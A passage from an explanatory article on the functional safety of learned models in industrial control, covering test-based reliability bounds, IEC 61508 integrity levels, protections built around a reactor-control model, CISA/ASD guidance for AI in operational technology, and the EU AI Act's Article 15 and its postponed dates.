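The bound holds only for conditions like those in the trials. If 2% of the trials at the first substation took place in very cold hours, 3,000 clean trials include only 60 cold ones. For cold hours the bound is then 3/60, or 5%, which is fifty times weaker. The trials must also be independent, and 3,000 readings from one quiet week are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Retraining keeps a forecaster accurate but produces a different model, so strictly speaking the count of trials must start again.

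The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives the same warning about test data that differ from the data in use. It suggests including rare but harmful events in the tests in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. Engineers at the substation could run 3,000 trials on recorded or simulated cold weather, though this approach only works for dangers they have thought of.

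IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. It defines four safety integrity levels (SIL), each with a maximum rate of dangerous failure. These limits use one scale for functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that act often or continuously. The table also shows how much failure-free testing the 3/n bound would require.

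| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean trials | Failures per hour, below | Clean running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

A thousand identical machines could collect 3,400 years of running time in less than four years. But they would all run the same model, and if they all worked in mild weather, the result would be weak evidence of how they would perform in a cold winter.

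Makers of conventional safety equipment don't usually prove these rates by testing alone either. They calculate the hardware's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes, so the standard requires a strict development process in which engineers write a precise specification and check the program against it. That approach fits a trained model badly, because nobody can write down exactly which pixel patterns count as fog.

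The technical report therefore sorts AI components into three classes:

- In Class I, engineers can develop and review the component under existing safety standards.
- In Class II, existing standards leave gaps that extra tests and design methods can fill.
- In Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

Deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries that run them can be in Class I. The report also takes into account how the component is used. Its example scheme allows learning only during development for any component that forms part of a safety function, helps engineers develop one or can affect one indirectly. A forecaster that keeps updating its parameters in service is acceptable only if it is isolated so that it can't affect the safety function. That rules out the kind of continual adaptation that rescued the French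 load forecasts in 2020, at least where safety depends on the result.

### Protections around the model

Since engineers can rarely prove enough about the model itself, they usually build protections around it. An imaginary chemical plant has a reactor in which two liquids react and give off heat. A model sets the rate at which a pump feeds in one of the liquids, with the aim of making as much product as possible. The reactor normally runs at 180 °C and could burst above 220 °C. The plant's engineers add four protections:

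- They define the operating conditions. They tested the model with cooling water between 5 and 25 °C, and outside that range a simple controller with fixed rules takes over.
- They monitor the inputs. The simple controller also takes over if two thermometers differ by more than 3 °C or if a reading freezes.
- They bound the output. If the model asks for a feed rate outside 20 to 50 kg per minute, software replaces it with the nearest limit.
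- They keep an independent safety function. A separate thermometer and a simple electrical circuit close the feed valve at 200 °C, whatever the model's output.

Closing the valve does not cool the reactor at once, because the liquid already inside keeps reacting. Suppose the cooling system then reduces the rate of temperature rise by 0.4 °C per minute every minute. If the temperature was rising at $r$ °C per minute when the valve closed, it climbs by another

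$$\frac{r^2}{2 \times 0.4}$$

degrees, which is the braking-distance formula with temperature in place of distance. At 2 °C per minute the reactor peaks at 205 °C. At 4 °C per minute it reaches 220 °C, where it could burst. The limits on the feed rate therefore have to keep the rise well below 4 °C per minute, or the safety circuit will act too late. The Bureau of Indian Standards document makes the general point that fixed limits on a controller's output are often unsuitable for systems with inertia, and that a monitor has to intervene while a safe state is still within reach.

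This arrangement makes safety much easier to prove. If the safety circuit fails on one demand in 1,000, and the model drives the reactor to 200 °C less than once a year, an accident should happen less than once in 1,000 years. By the 3/n rule, with $n$ in years, the engineers need about three years without the model driving the reactor to 200 °C to show that it does so less than once a year. If they relied on the model alone, they would need about 3,000 such years to show the same accident rate.

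The model still affects the risk, even though it is not part of the safety circuit. Suppose the old controller let the reactor reach 200 °C once in ten years and the model lets it happen once a year. The circuit is as reliable as before, but it has to work ten times as often, so accidents become ten times as likely.

Multiplying the two rates is also valid only if the model and the circuit fail independently. If both used the same thermometer, a reading stuck at 180 °C could lead the model to overheat the reactor and keep the valve open. If such a shared fault caused 1% of the demands on the circuit, the circuit would fail on about 1.1% of demands instead of 0.1%.

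Some designs use several models and take a majority vote. If three models each make errors independently in 1% of cases, at least two will be wrong together in only about 0.03%. Real models share training data and sensors, so they tend to be wrong together more often. The technical report recommends varying the development team, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. It also allows the monitor to be a learned model if engineers can justify its independence from the main model. The main model's own confidence can't replace the monitor because, according to the report, classifiers "often fail silently".

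### What the protections miss

One day the plant receives a delivery that is more reactive than usual. The right feed rate would be 30 kg per minute, but the model has no input for reactivity and sets 45. The cooling water is in range, the thermometers agree and 45 is within the limits, so none of the first three protections responds. The temperature climbs, and at 200 °C the circuit closes the valve. The plant loses a batch, but nobody is hurt.

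With a different impurity, the same wrong setting might produce a toxic by-product without extra heat. The safety circuit would not react, because it measures only temperature. An independent safety function protects against the hazards that its designers identified and equipped it to measure.

Tighter limits would catch more wrong settings. If the engineers allowed only 29 to 31 kg per minute, the model could never set the rate to 45, but it would have almost nothing left to optimize. According to the technical report, simple limits can make a learned controller behave like the limiter, which removes the reason for using a learned controller.

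Shutting down is also not always safe. At the first substation, the forecast of 80 MW on the evening of the stuck thermometer would pass any sensible check on the output. If the load then exceeds what the transformer can carry, a protective relay can disconnect the transformer, which protects it but leaves homes without heating on a very cold night. Some wrong outputs never look unusual. A maintenance model that reports "no fault" every day stays within its limits even on the day before a bearing fails.

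### The guidance for industrial plant

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The voluntary guidance covers AI in the computer systems that control physical equipment in critical infrastructure, such as water treatment and power supply. It sets no numerical limits on error or failure rates.

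CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a model can be only as effective as its training data, and that good sensor data are hard to collect from equipment spread over many sites. Safety-related edge cases are especially hard to capture. The 60 cold hours illustrate the same problem, since a plant has the fewest records of the events that matter most for safety.

The agencies warn that a model's accuracy can drift downward over time, for instance after changes to the production process. They ask operators to log inputs and outputs, set safe operating bounds and use anomaly detection. They also want operators to know how often a model raises false alarms, how often it misses real problems, and how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real events.

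If a model only makes recommendations, the agencies say operators can review them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They urge caution with systems that control equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices, and they recommend limiting such control when no person is involved in the decision. They also recognise that staff who rely on a model may lose the skill to run the plant without it, so staff should practise checking its output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or what they can see and hear.

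The guidance recommends failsafes that return the system to conventional automation or manual operation when the model's performance falls below set thresholds. It also recommends that operators update their existing safety and emergency procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail.

The agencies stop short of banning language models, but they write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because it is unreliable and can invent answers. They accept some AI near the equipment, such as small predictive models inside local controllers that help to balance loads or maintain a known safe state. They expect language models to be used mostly in the business systems, on data exported from the plant.

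One worked example in the guidance is less careful than the rest. An imaginary company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. Missing a failure would usually be worse, but none of the three measures of success (less downtime, lower maintenance costs and more effective equipment) counts missed failures directly. A plant could meet all three targets with a model that overlooks the rarest and most dangerous fault, in a year when that fault doesn't occur.

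### Article 15 and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these recommendations into law for systems it classifies as high-risk. Its main provision on reliability, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lives. The provider must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, whether inside it or in its surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.

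A separate rule requires providers of systems that keep learning in service to reduce the risk that biased outputs shape the data those systems learn from next. For example, if a shop stocks little of a product because the forecast was low, it will sell little of it, and the low sales will seem to confirm the forecast.

*Recital 75*, a passage from the Act's introductory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the example of mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. This is close to the reactor's first protection.

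Article 15 gives no figure for any of this and doesn't mention stated confidence or calibration. A single threshold would make little sense for both a crane and a sepsis alert. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on a system's purpose, design and surroundings, so the tests and thresholds have to differ too. But a provider can then declare 95% accuracy measured on data from an ordinary year, and a buyer can't tell from that figure how accurate the system will be in an unusual one.

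The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements shortly before the first of them were due to apply.

| AI systems | Original date | Date after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, including safety components in electricity, gas and water supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
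| Safety components in machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028, through the EU's machinery law |
| Safety components in cars and aircraft | Through separate laws for each sector | Unchanged, with no common date |

Article 15 therefore does not apply directly to a driver-assistance system or an aircraft. When the EU writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements "into account", which leaves it more freedom than having to apply them unchanged. For machinery, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the existing law.

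The change also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system that serves only efficiency, convenience or performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This distinction can be hard to apply. The model in the reactor is meant to increase output, for example, but its errors can overheat the reactor. The manufacturer might argue that the safety circuit would prevent an accident, but it is unclear from the text whether that is enough to take the model out of the high-risk category.

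A transitional rule leaves a larger gap. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Systems for other buyers must comply only if their design changes significantly, but a model can become much less accurate as the world changes, even with the same design. The rule may even discourage companies from retraining old models, if regulators treat retraining as a significant change. Other product-safety laws still apply.

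### Unfinished standards

The European Union gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows the officially recognised standards can presume that it meets the law. Without them, each company has to decide for itself what "appropriate" robustness means.

In October 2025, the European standards bodies adopted measures to speed up the development of standards for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls these measures exceptional and temporary. By July 2026, the bodies had published a standard on quality management, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a summary from Luxembourg. The standards on risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity were still drafts.

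The standards that correspond most closely to Article 15 are further behind. DIN, the German standards institute, lists separate projects on accuracy and robustness under its *AI trustworthiness framework*. Both have a start date of 4 August 2026, two days after Article 15 was first due to apply, though they may build on earlier drafts. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules once standards and other tools were ready, or after a maximum delay. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The requirements could therefore take effect in December 2027 without a finished standard on robustness.

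A new international specification is meant to set requirements, whereas the 2024 technical report only describes methods. The scope in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* covers requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and for AI that engineers use to design safety functions. The specification would supplement standards such as IEC 61508, not replace them. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, and the whole series was still in development in July. A related draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical test methods.

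For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, such as when a camera system fails to recognise an obstacle in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI. In aviation, the European regulator EASA issued guidance in 2024 for machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them, and left guidance on more autonomous systems for later.

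### Advice or control

Regulators and engineers disagree about how much authority a learned component should have. The cautious view is that it should only advise. The December 2025 guidance tends toward this view for industrial plant. The time needed for testing also supports it, since nobody can run a reactor for 3,000 years before trusting the model. A person may also have information the model lacks, such as that the latest delivery had an odd smell.

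A system labelled advisory can still control decisions in practice. If operators accept 98% of its recommendations, including the wrong ones, the model effectively makes almost every decision that matters. If they check each one carefully, they may respond too slowly, as drivers can when a driver-assistance system hands control back to them. IEC 61508 ranks warnings and instructions to users last among its ways of reducing risk, after safer design and protective devices.

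The opposing view is that a monitored model should be allowed to take control if it is safer than the person or fixed rules it replaces. French railway engineers have long applied a similar principle, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the old one. Some places also have no conventional alternative. A camera with a learned model might spot a person lying behind a machine where no simple sensor would, and a ban on learned safety functions would leave that person unprotected.

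The better the existing method is, the harder it is for a company to test this claim. If human operators let a reactor overheat once in ten years, the company needs about 30 years of operation without overheating to show that a model does better. Ten similar plants could collect that in three years. If the existing method fails once in 1,000 years, no realistic trial can show an improvement. Testing can therefore justify replacing a mediocre method but not an excellent one, and only for conditions that occurred during the trial.

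A partial compromise is to let the model trigger a safety action but never block one. At the reactor, a second model could close the feed valve early if it predicted trouble, but it could not hold the valve open against the safety circuit. If it caught 90% of the cases that the circuit misses, failures would fall from one demand in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Even if it caught none, the circuit would still work as before. The drawback is unnecessary shutdowns, which cost money and create dangers when the plant restarts. The company must also keep maintaining the old circuit, because if managers test it less often on the strength of the model, the plant's safety will depend on the model.
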